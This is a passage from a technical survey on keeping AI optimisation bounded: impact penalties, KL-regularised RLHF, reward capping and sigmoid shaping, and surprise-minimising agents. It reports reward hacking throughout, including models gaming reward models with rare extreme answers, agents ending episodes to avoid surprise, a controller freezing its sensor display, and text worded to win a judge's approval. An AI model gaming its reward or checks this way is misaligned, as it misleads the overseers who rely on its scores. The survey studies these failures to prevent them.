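A larger set of auxiliary rewards might include some that the second robot's existence would affect. Armstrong expected that a set rich enough to do this would paralyse the agent, though a commenter disputed that. A more hopeful respondent argued that the flaw lies in how the formula defines the agent's power, and that a better definition might fix it without anyone having to specify human values. The respondent called this the main open problem for such measures. The corridor is a thought experiment, and most agents would find it hard to build a capable helper. But the objection seems right about the formula, because a penalty on one agent's abilities does not cover anyone else's abilities.

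### Penalties on language-model agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from agents in tiny worlds. The closest test on language models is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapted attainable utility preservation to text-based adventure games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each available action a preference rating. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored every action, with each copy judging a different ethical dimension, such as honesty or harm. The penalty for an action was the sum of the differences between its five scores and those of a baseline action. The system chose the action for which the rating minus λ times the penalty was highest.

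The weight λ was not fixed. It rose after each avoidable ethical violation and fell slightly otherwise, so as to hold the rate of violations at a chosen target. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting, the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
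| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The reward figures have margins of error of 7 to 13 points, so the apparent gain in the fourth row could be due to chance, but the violations did fall. In a test on coding tasks, the rate of harmful choices also stayed near its targets.

The games didn't let the agent do nothing, so the baseline was whichever action another copy of Sonnet judged to have the fewest violations. That makes the baseline much safer than inaction, but a designer who can already identify the least harmful action has solved much of the problem. The system also compared each action with an alternative at the same moment, as stepwise inaction does, and the scores were judgments about actions, not measurements of what the agent could still achieve. The experiment therefore didn't test for interference or offsetting, and no published work seems to have tested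 language-model agents for either.

*RLVP* (2026) penalises specific acts instead. It trains language-model agents with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for breaking named rules, such as a rule to read a record before changing it. Violations fell to nearly zero on its system-administration and customer-service tasks, while the success rate stayed high. The agent has no baseline to restore, so it has no reason to interfere or offset, but the penalty covers only the rules that somebody thought to write down.

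## Matching a distribution and capping the reward in language-model training

Developers who train a language model with human feedback usually reward it for answers that a reward model scores highly and penalise it for drifting from a baseline, which is the language model before this stage of training. This objective can be described as that of a maximiser with an impact penalty or that of an agent that tries to match a target.

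### A penalty that defines a target

Let π(x) be the probability that the trained model gives the answer x, π0(x) the probability that the starting model gives it, and r(x) its reward. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward. Researchers have seen milder forms, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

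The usual remedy is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π0)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln π(x) − ln π0(x) over the trained model's own answers, measured in nats. Putting both terms under one average gives

J(π) = −β · E[ln π(x) − ln π0(x) − r(x)/β]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(x)/β):

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

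Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that ln π0(x) + r(x)/β equals ln π*(x) + ln Z, so

J(π) = −β · KL(π, π*) + β · ln Z

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. The best policy is therefore π*. Korbak and colleagues prove this for β = 1, and the same steps work for any positive β.

Suppose a grower asks the model how to revive a wilting tomato plant. The two acceptable answers are more water and shade. The starting model gives them equally often, but the reward for advising more water is 2.2 points higher. With β = 1, watering becomes nine times as likely as shade, so the target is 90% and 10%. With β = 0.5 it would be about 99% and 1%, and with β = 4 about 63% and 37%.

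### Why the less likely answer survives

An agent could also treat ln π*(x) as an ordinary reward and maximise its average. With a target of 90% and 10%, it would behave differently from an agent that matches the target:

| How often the model advises watering | Average log-probability under the target | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| 95% | −0.215 | 0.017 |
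| 90% | −0.325 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.545 | 0.044 |

The maximiser always advises watering, because −0.105 is the best value in the middle column. The matcher advises shade a tenth of the time. The two columns differ because the KL divergence includes a credit for the unpredictability of the model's own answers, which is 0.325 nats for a 90–10 mixture and zero for a model that always gives the same answer. The matcher has a target probability for each answer and is penalised for giving an answer too often as well as too rarely, though not necessarily by the same amount.

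The same thing is visible from the maximiser's side if the penalty becomes part of the reward:

r′(x) = r(x) − β · ln(π(x)/π0(x))

An answer's adjusted reward falls as the model gives it more often. With β = 1 and rewards of 2.2 for watering and 0 for shade, both answers have an adjusted reward of about 1.6 when the model advises watering 90% of the time, so it gains nothing by giving either answer more often. At 95%, watering has a lower adjusted reward than shade, so the model gains by advising watering less often.

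A model trained to match a distribution keeps the target's less likely answers only if the match is close. Because the divergence averages over the model's own answers, dropping the advice about shade adds only 0.105 nats. If it averaged over the target's answers instead, dropping that advice would make the divergence infinite. The training method generative distributional control minimises the divergence in this other direction. That objective is not equivalent to maximising a reward, yet Korbak and colleagues report comparable results. They conclude that training with a KL penalty succeeds because it matches a distribution, since pure reward maximisation degrades the text and matching works without reward maximisation.

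That seems a reasonable explanation for the variety and fluency of the text, but it is a less complete account of training. For example, they concede that it doesn't explain why the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from π0, and that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### A wrong reward gives a wrong target

Matching the target distribution does not correct errors in r. If the reward model overrates an answer by e points, the target multiplies that answer's odds by exp(e/β). Suppose the starting model recommends a harmful pesticide in 1% of its answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives those answers 3 points and all others 0. The harmful advice then makes up 17% of the target distribution when β = 1 and 80% when β = 0.5.

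When the reward is wrong, a model that matches the target distribution perfectly does more harm than one that matches it only partly. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one poorly, and better training can fix only poor approximation. Training toward a target distribution fixes collapse but doesn't correct a wrong reward.

### How little divergence an extreme reward needs

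Kwa and colleagues prove four theorems about how well staying close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, protects against a wrong reward. Like their theorems on pass marks, these distinguish between heavy and light tails. As before, the proxy U is the sum of the true objective V and an error X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every s > 0.

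- *Theorem 1.* If Q is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε above zero, some distribution P has a mean above M and KL(P, Q) below ε.
- *Theorem 2.* If Q is light-tailed, a limit on KL(P, Q) also limits the mean of P. As the divergence goes to zero, P's mean approaches Q's.
- *Theorem 3.* If the rewards of the starting model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward above any M and a divergence from the starting model below any ε. This assumes that actions have predictable results and that the reward depends only on the final state, as it does when a model writes a text and the reward model scores it.
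- *Theorem 4.* If V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the average V under the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

An example shows how Theorem 1 works. Suppose nearly all answers have a reward of 0, but one bizarre answer has a reward of 1,000 and a probability of 0.0001. Raising its probability to 0.01 lifts the average reward by 9.9. The divergence is

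0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.036 nats

If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy could gain at most 0.27 for the same divergence. And when more extreme rewards exist and are not too rare, the agent can get the same gain for even less:

| Reward of the bizarre answer | Starting probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | Divergence in nats |
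|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 9.9 | 0.036 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 0.00000008 |

The proof of Theorem 1 uses the same construction. It moves a probability of about c/t to rewards above t, which raises the average reward by at least c in the limit. The divergence approaches zero as t grows, because such rewards were not very improbable under the original heavy-tailed distribution.

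If V is light-tailed, Theorem 2 applies to it. As a policy's divergence from the starting model goes to zero, its proxy score can still be very high, while its average V approaches the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The formula for π* gives another way to see the problem. With heavy-tailed rewards, the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers is infinite, whatever β is. Z is then infinite too, so no target distribution exists, and J has no maximum. (A real model has only finitely many possible answers, so its rewards can be heavy-tailed only in effect. The target then exists but puts nearly all its weight on the extreme answers.)

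Theorem 4 holds because, with U = V + X, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the target therefore gives high values of V the same weight as it would if the reward model made no errors. For standard normal V and X with β = 0.5, the average V and the average error both rise to 2, for a divergence of 4 nats. A perfect reward model would reach the same average V with a divergence of 2 nats, so half the divergence only raises the average error, but this does not lower the average V. The theorem also requires tails thin enough to keep Z finite at every β, as normal tails are. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice.

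### A cap on each answer and a target for the average

A designer can prevent the catastrophic case by capping the reward for each answer. If no answer can earn more than 20, increasing the probability of the bizarre answer to 0.01 raises the average reward by only 0.2, with the same KL divergence of 0.036 nats.

More generally, suppose every reward lies between 0 and B. Then Z is at least 1, and

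π*(x) ≤ π0(x) · exp(B/β)

This bound has the same form as the guarantee for a quantiliser, with exp(B/β) in place of 1/q. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, no answer can become more than 7.4 times as likely as it was, so expected harm can rise by at most that factor. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound gives very little protection.

Limiting only the *average* reward can make the problem worse. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent whose objective is a bounded function of E[U], minus a KL penalty. Once the average is high, the agent gains almost nothing from more reward, so it reduces its divergence instead. It can keep the average high and the divergence low by giving ordinary answers nearly always and an extreme one very rarely.

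A target for the average reward creates the same incentive. Suppose the agent must raise its average reward by about 10 while staying as close as possible to the starting model. If ordinary rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 5, raising them all by 10 moves the agent 2 nats from the starting model, while giving the bizarre answer 1% of the time moves it only 0.036 nats. The agent therefore meets its target by gaming the reward model, and 99% of its answers are no better than before.

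This trick works for an agent that minimises (E[U] − 10)², the squared deviation of the average reward, but not for one that minimises E[(U − 10)²], the average squared deviation. Under the second formula, an answer with a reward of 1,000 has a penalty of 980,100, so giving it 1% of the time adds about 9,800 to the expected penalty.

An ordinary maximiser with a KL penalty need not end up with the rare extreme answer either. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that its reward and its divergence both keep growing during training, which might let V grow too. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence at a chosen value. Their informal argument considers an agent that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it gives an extreme answer and how extreme that answer is. To raise its score without raising the divergence, the agent makes the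 extreme answers more extreme and offsets the added divergence by letting quality slip. When the average reward is already large, this loses much less reward than giving extreme answers less often.

Capping is also a mistake when extreme values are real, as they are for trading profits.

Random samples of text mostly suggested that rewards from real reward models have light tails, but samples can miss rare extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an automated search that changed a text piece by piece to raise its score from a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The best text it found had a reward of only about 2.2. The starting language model was so unlikely to write this text that a policy giving it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13.35 nats, while the average reward would rise by 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only answers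 from the best one in 630,000. For this reward model and search method, exploits of the kind in Theorem 3 were not worth using.

### Stopping at the proxy point

Light tails don't rule out proxy gaming, because quality can fall without any extreme rewards. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold standard" reward model as a stand-in for human ratings. Its score first rose and then fell as a language model maximised the score from a different reward model. If quality peaks at a certain proxy score, a designer might tell the agent to aim for that score and no higher.

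In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. METEOR measures how closely the words of a reply match those of a reference reply. The intent score measures whether the two replies do the same kind of thing, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity served as the true objective.

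When the model maximised either reward alone, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The researchers call the turning point the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two individual proxy points, because the rewards are correlated.

They compared several ways to use these points:

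| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty |
| Squared deviation | Minimises the squared distance of each reward from its proxy point |
| Lower limits | Stays close to the starting model while keeping each average reward at or above its point |
| Upper limits | Maximises the rewards while keeping each average at or below its point |
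| Exact targets | Stays close to the starting model while keeping each average at its point |

In the method with exact targets, the training procedure keeps adjusting the weight on each reward. If the average intent score is too low, its weight rises. If the score is too high, the weight can become negative, which rewards the model for lowering the score. If the method uses lower limits instead, the weight cannot fall below zero, so nothing pushes an excessive score back down.

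Exact targets and lower limits gave the best evaluation scores over the course of training, beating both ordinary training and the squared deviation, and exact targets were slightly ahead at the end. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the changing weights, since ordinary training and the squared deviation both need weights fixed in advance. The squared deviation also has no explicit term for staying close to the starting model, and it penalises variation between replies as well as a wrong average. Its lower scores therefore don't show that squared-deviation targets are bad in themselves. Upper limits did worse than exact targets, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

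The proxy points had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the model improve quickly but level off at a lower score, while setting them 10% too high made it push the rewards past their useful range. Using the two turning points found separately also gave worse results than using the joint peak. In a test with three times as much training, exact targets held up better than ordinary training.

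The researchers needed ten preliminary training runs to find the points, and had to keep measuring the true objective throughout. To make the comparison fair, they also used ten runs each to choose the weights for ordinary training and for the squared deviation. They then tested a method that adjusts the targets during a single run, which was twice as long as the others. It tries nearby pairs of values and moves towards those with better evaluations. This method did well, but the range of attainable pairs was small, so its first guesses may already have been good. All of these methods need some access to the true objective.

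These targets are for averages, which Kwa and colleagues warn about. The model could not reach them here through a rare answer with an extreme score, because neither score can become very large for a single reply. With an unbounded reward model, the same method could encourage such answers.

### Ceilings and S-shaped rewards

A reward that levels off is simpler, because it needs no target for the average. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested many such rewards on Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used another language model to compare its answers with those of the starting model.

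The simplest change was to cap the reward, for example with min(r, 5). Lower caps reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

They then compared different shapes. The one they recommend applies a sigmoid, or S-shaped function, to an answer's lead over a reference answer from the starting model:

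reward = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

An answer that the reward model scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points raises the reward to 0.88, 4 points to 0.98 and 8 points to 0.9997. The first two points of lead therefore add over twenty times as much reward as the step from 4 to 8. The reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that people will prefer the answer to the reference.

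After one pass through the training data, the win rates on a separate benchmark, adjusted for the length of the answers, were:

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50% | 899 |
| Reward model's score, unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 48% | 1,556 |
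| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 71% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward failed completely even though it has an upper limit, probably because that limit depends on the running average and so rises with the model's scores. A factory's plan rises in the same way when it is based on last year's output. The logarithm of a sigmoid, which has a fixed upper limit but no lower one, did better than the unchanged score but worse than the rewards that are limited on both sides.

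The position of the sigmoid's steep part also mattered. Shifting the sigmoid to the right, so that the reward stayed low at first and then rose abruptly, gave lower win rates early in training and led to gaming later. When the researchers continued training for a second pass, the model trained with the rescaled score began to decline, while the one trained with the sigmoid kept a high win rate. The reward model's predicted preference tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, which may be one reason for the difference.

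A sigmoid never changes the order of two answers to the same question, so without a KL penalty, an ideal maximiser would choose the same answer whether or not the sigmoid was applied. The sigmoid's benefit must come from the smaller gains at high scores, which affect the balance with the penalty or the training process. The theoretical limit on π* is of little use here, because the main experiments used a penalty weight β of only 0.005, and with rewards between 0 and 1, exp(B/β) is then e²⁰⁰. The trained model must have stayed far from its target.

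Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make those predictions hard to learn. In further tests, the sigmoid prevented a collapse of the win rate in two larger models trained with PPO. Its effect was smaller under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the unchanged reward, and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate ended slightly higher with the unchanged reward, at about 84% compared with 81% with the sigmoid.

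These experiments show that limiting the reward can prevent severe failures, but they don't separate the effect of weaker incentives from that of better arithmetic. Fu and colleagues also found that the sigmoid had little effect on the best checkpoint, the version of the model saved at its peak. It mainly gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell.

### Rewarding everything above a threshold

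In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) shape the reward to address the opposite concern, that a KL penalty can keep a model too close to the starting model's biases. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader knows how useful each answer is to the user and assigns it a reward between 0 and B. The follower, the language model, responds with the corresponding π*.

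In their example, the starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the leader uses those values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and the average value to the user is 1.23. If the leader instead exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral answer rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

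The best reward under the limit B is B for every answer whose value is above a threshold m, and 0 for every answer below it. Raising the reward of a single answer slightly makes the model give that answer more often and all the others less often. This raises the average value if the answer is better than the current average, and lowers it if the answer is worse. The leader should therefore set the reward to B for every above-average answer and to 0 for every below-average one, so m has to equal the average value that the resulting model achieves. A computer can find m by repeatedly halving a range that contains it, using a sample of the starting model's answers.

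Such a threshold brings back the cliff that leads people to falsify results just below a target. Wang and colleagues found the sharp version too sensitive and replaced it with

reward = B/(1 + exp(−α(r − m)))

where α sets the steepness. The formula that Fu and colleagues chose is the same one with B = 1, α = 1 and the reference answer's score as the threshold. One team wanted to stop the model from chasing high scores and the other wanted to pull it harder towards good answers, and both arrived at a sigmoid.

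The experiments steered Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B while they wrote their answers, without changing the models themselves. In one setting, the researchers compared the soft threshold with a plain cap, using two methods of steering. Higher is better:

| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Learned reward, unchanged | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Learned reward, capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
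| Soft threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

A cap gives every answer above B the same reward, so the steering no longer favours the highest-scoring ones. But the scores in the table come from the learned reward model, which the theory treats as the user's true values. They show that the soft threshold achieves a higher proxy reward, not whether it reduces gaming. In a separate check, GPT-4 rated the answers from the soft threshold at least as good as those from the unchanged reward in about 67% of comparisons. This is only modest support for the soft threshold, because the figure counts ties in its favour.

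### When the error is close to the starting model

KL penalties and fixed caps limit how far a model will go for a high score. They help most when the reward model's worst errors concern answers that the starting model rarely gives. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, published in September, constructs a case in which the error concerns the most common answer. It is a calculation with five possible outputs and involves no language model:

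| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The proxy is nearly right about four of the outputs but badly overrates output *a*. The optimiser can only tilt the starting distribution towards either end of the list, and only by a limited amount. It chooses the tilt with the highest average proxy reward, which produces output *a* 92% of the time. This raises the average proxy reward from 0.75 to 0.87 but lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.042, with a divergence of only 0.44 nats from the starting distribution.

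Wahi also gives a general limit on the damage. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most

M · √(KL/2)

Here M is 0.95, so a divergence of 0.44 nats allows a change of up to 0.44, and the actual change is 0.39. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.05, the designer would have to keep the divergence below about 0.006 nats, which would leave the model almost no room to improve.

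With a different proxy, which overrates the rare outputs d and e, the same limited optimiser raised the true reward to 0.60, while picking the best-scoring of 4,096 samples lowered the true reward to about 0.10. So limiting the size of the change protected against errors far from the starting distribution but failed against an error in the middle of it. Small changes can also have large effects on scores in practice. Wahi cites a deployed system in which a revised prompt that used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects did not change.

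A cap would stop the true reward from falling in the five-output example but would not raise it. If the proxy reward were capped at 0.5, then a, b and c would tie, and even a strong optimiser would keep them in their original proportions, giving a true reward of about 0.31. An agent that picks the output closest to a target could do much better or much worse. With a target of 0.85 it would choose c, the best output, and with a target of 0.90 it would choose a, the worst. The designer cannot tell from the proxy scores alone which target is right.

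## Agents that minimise surprise

Training with a KL penalty makes a language model match a target distribution over its own answers. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, applies a similar idea to everything an agent does. The agent has no separate reward, only a distribution over the states or observations it prefers, and it acts so that what happens to it matches that distribution.

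The agent has a model of how its actions change the world and how the world produces its observations. After each observation, it updates its beliefs about the current state. It then predicts where each plan would lead, scores the predictions against its preferences, and uses the scores to choose an action. Researchers have used this method to simulate human behaviour and to control robots.

### Risk and ambiguity

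The score for a plan is its expected free energy, G, and lower is better. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it for a plan a as

G(a) = KL(Q(s | a), C(s)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

Q(s | a) is the agent's prediction of the states the plan will produce, and C(s) is the preferred distribution. P(o | s) is the probability of observation o in state s, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

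The first term, called risk, measures how far the prediction is from the preferences. Suppose the greenhouse controller prefers air temperatures that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C:

| Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Risk in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1 °C | 0 |
| 20 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.32 |
| 21 °C | 1 °C | 0.50 |
| 20 °C | 2 °C | 0.81 |

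Unlike a controller with a squared penalty, this one loses points for holding the temperature too steady. The reason is that KL divergence includes a credit for unpredictability, as it does in language-model training:

risk = E[−ln C(s)] − H(Q(s | a))

The surprise of a state s is −ln C(s). It is large when s is improbable under the preferences, whether or not anyone would feel surprised.

The second term, ambiguity, measures how noisy the agent's observations would be. If humid air makes the thermometer flicker at random between two readings, every humid hour adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The controller therefore has a reason to keep the air dry, even if it has no preferences about humidity.

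### The dark room

One objection to the idea that agents minimise surprise is that such an agent would find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate over this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Friston, as the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. The theory is about H(s | m), the average surprise given a model m, rather than the entropy H(s), which is low in a dark room because hardly anything changes there. An animal whose model predicts light and food will find the room very surprising, while animals that evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark. Similarly, a controller that prefers 20 °C gains nothing from a greenhouse that stays predictably at 5 °C.

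This answers the objection, but only by relying on the right preferences. The information theorist shows how much depends on them by imagining four robots with cameras at a football match. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities in different ways. When a pink blob appears in the picture, they behave as follows:

| What the robot's probabilities are based on | What it does |
|---|---|
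| Light and solid objects | Moves about to get a sharper view of the blob, and crashes into a barrier |
| The statistics of the image itself | Nothing, because an image made of blobs is just what it expects |
| The texture of neighbouring pixels | Wanders off and finds a tartan flag in a back room |
| Real events, including the rules of football | Recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees |

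None of them films the match well. The physicist replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. That may work for evolution, if low surprise goes with survival. It doesn't help a designer who wants good footage, because the second robot has very little surprise and does nothing. The preferred distribution is a proxy for what the designer wants, and it can be wrong like any other proxy.

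In 2020, the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger would not drive an agent out of the room, because growing hunger is easy to predict. The reply that people predict they will not stay in dark rooms is, they argue, either false or trivially true, since a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour. They compare this reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding.

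Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimises expected free energy over a long period also seeks information. It leaves the room because learning about the world now reduces its prediction errors later. They add that the general principle is a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis. This matters more to psychologists than to engineers, who can use a formula that fits any behaviour. But such a formula can also encode mistaken preferences, and curiosity doesn't correct them. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, presumably only its preferences determine where it stays.

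### Surprise as the only objective

What happens if nobody supplies any preferences? Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise alone. Each agent keeps a running model, p, of the states it has visited so far in the episode, and its reward for reaching a new state s is

r = ln p(s)

Familiar states therefore bring more reward. In Tetris, the model records how often each square has held a block. If a square has been full 10% of the time, the agent gets a reward of −0.1 for finding it empty and −2.3 for finding it full. The target is a summary of the agent's own past, so the agent can shape it by choosing which states to visit early on.

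Berseth and colleagues expected this to produce useful behaviour in worlds that become disordered unless the agent acts:

| World | Source of disorder | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a small board | New pieces fill the board | To clear rows, with near-perfect play |
| Two scenarios from the shooting game Doom | Enemies throw fireballs | To avoid damage |
| Simulated humanoid near a cliff | It starts out sliding towards the edge | To brace itself against the ground |
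| Humanoid on a pedestal | Random pushes and flying boxes | To stay on |
| Humanoid on a treadmill | The platform moves backwards | To jump forward |
| Haunted house | Enemies chase the agent | To search for the doors to a safe room |

In Tetris, the agent did as well as one trained on the game's own reward, which was −1 for each lost game. The humanoid walked well on the treadmill only with an added reward for novelty, and the agent in the haunted house needed a similar bonus to discover the safe room. It then accepted more surprise at the start of an episode in exchange for much less later.

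The method is less useful in a world that stays orderly by itself, so Berseth and colleagues expected poor results on most Atari games. In one of the Doom scenarios, the agent's states had an estimated entropy 43.1 lower than under random play. In the Atari game Berzerk, the difference was 2.9, with a margin of error of 4.7.

An appendix describes how the agents reached low surprise in ways the researchers didn't want. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because the next one would begin in a similar state. In Tetris, they could end the game early by quickly stacking the pieces in a single tower. The researchers made the Doom agent invulnerable during training. They also changed Tetris so that losing cleared the board but didn't end the episode or erase the record of past states.

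This is an experimental version of the dark room. The agents in these two games learned to play well only after the researchers blocked an easier way to avoid surprise. The cliff and pedestal results are more robust, because the humanoids also fell less often when a fall didn't end the episode.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that penalising surprise might also reduce the gaming of a badly specified reward, since it discourages unusual behaviour. They did not test this. The idea seems plausible where familiar behaviour is good, but in Doom, dying early was also familiar to the agent. A designer can influence what counts as familiar by filling the agent's record with examples before it starts. Given eight recordings of walking, a humanoid that was also rewarded for walking learned faster and fell less. The examples then act as a target, which the designer again has to choose.

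### The noisy screen

Many designers do the opposite and reward an agent for novelty or surprise, to make it explore. Such an agent has a different weakness. Imagine a screen of 100 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random in every frame. The surprise of a frame is

100 × ln 2 = 69 nats

and it stays at 69 however long the agent watches, because no amount of learning helps to predict the next frame. An agent rewarded for surprise can earn more by standing in front of the screen than by exploring a building it has already begun to understand. An agent that minimises surprise would turn the screen off or walk away.

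Berseth and colleagues compared their agents with two kinds of novelty-seeking agents. An agent could find plenty of novelty in these worlds without doing anything useful, even though they had no noisy screen. In Tetris, the novelty-seekers made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. The novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, falling in many different ways.

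One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for making wrong ones. Random static then earns nothing, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. Minimising expected free energy has a similar effect. If the agent's model treats the static as noise, each frame adds 69 nats of ambiguity and provides no information about anything else. An agent can therefore be curious without being drawn to the screen, though it may first have to watch long enough to learn that the static has no pattern.

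### Two ways to reach a match

An agent whose predictions don't match its observations can change the world or change the prediction. Sun and Firestone give the example of a thirsty person who predicts drinking a glass of water. The person can remove the mismatch by finding water and drinking it, or by predicting that they won't drink. The second option is often easier, which raises the question of why the agent would ever act.

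The standard algorithm keeps the preferred distribution C fixed, so new observations change the agent's beliefs about the world but not its preferences.

The agent chooses its beliefs to fit its model and the observations so far, and only then compares plans with its preferences. So it can't believe whatever it likes about the present either. If the thermometer has shown 5 °C all night, the belief that the greenhouse is warm fits the readings badly.

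Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add in *Controlled Optimism* that living things have some predictions about the body with high innate precision, which means that these predictions carry a lot of weight against the evidence. Sun and Firestone doubt that such predictions can be unrevisable, citing the philosopher Colin Klein's point that people who fast or go on hunger strike seem to revise their predictions about eating and drinking. An engineer can avoid this problem by fixing C in the software, as long as the agent cannot access that part of it.

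None of this protects the sensor. Suppose the controller prefers the same distribution as before, in whole degrees, and its thermometer is accurate. On a cold night it can heat the greenhouse to only about 17 °C:

| Plan | Risk if C covers readings | Risk if C covers air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night, honest heating to 20 °C | 0 | 0 |
| Cold night, honest heating to 17 °C | 4.2 | 4.2 |
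| Cold night, same heating, display frozen at 20 °C | 1.0 | 4.2 |

If the controller has preferences over readings, it gains by freezing the display on the cold night, like an agent with a delusion box. On the ordinary night it loses by freezing the display, because a reading that never varies doesn't match a preferred distribution with some spread. If the controller has preferences over the air temperature instead, freezing the display doesn't reduce the risk on either night.

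The ambiguity term gives less protection than its name suggests. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C shows the same reading in every state, so it has no noise and its ambiguity is zero. A working thermometer with some noise has higher ambiguity. Being unable to measure the temperature could deter only a controller that plans more than one step ahead.

### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how the choice of C affects behaviour. Their agents started in one corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles and had four moves to reach the opposite corner. They could always see which tile they were on, but had to learn what each action did. Of the 256 possible plans, six led to the goal.

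The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it according to distance from that tile. A shaped preference names a different tile for each step, which marks out a route, while an unshaped one names only the final tile. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes:

| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
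| Shaped | All agents succeeded from episode 8 onwards | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
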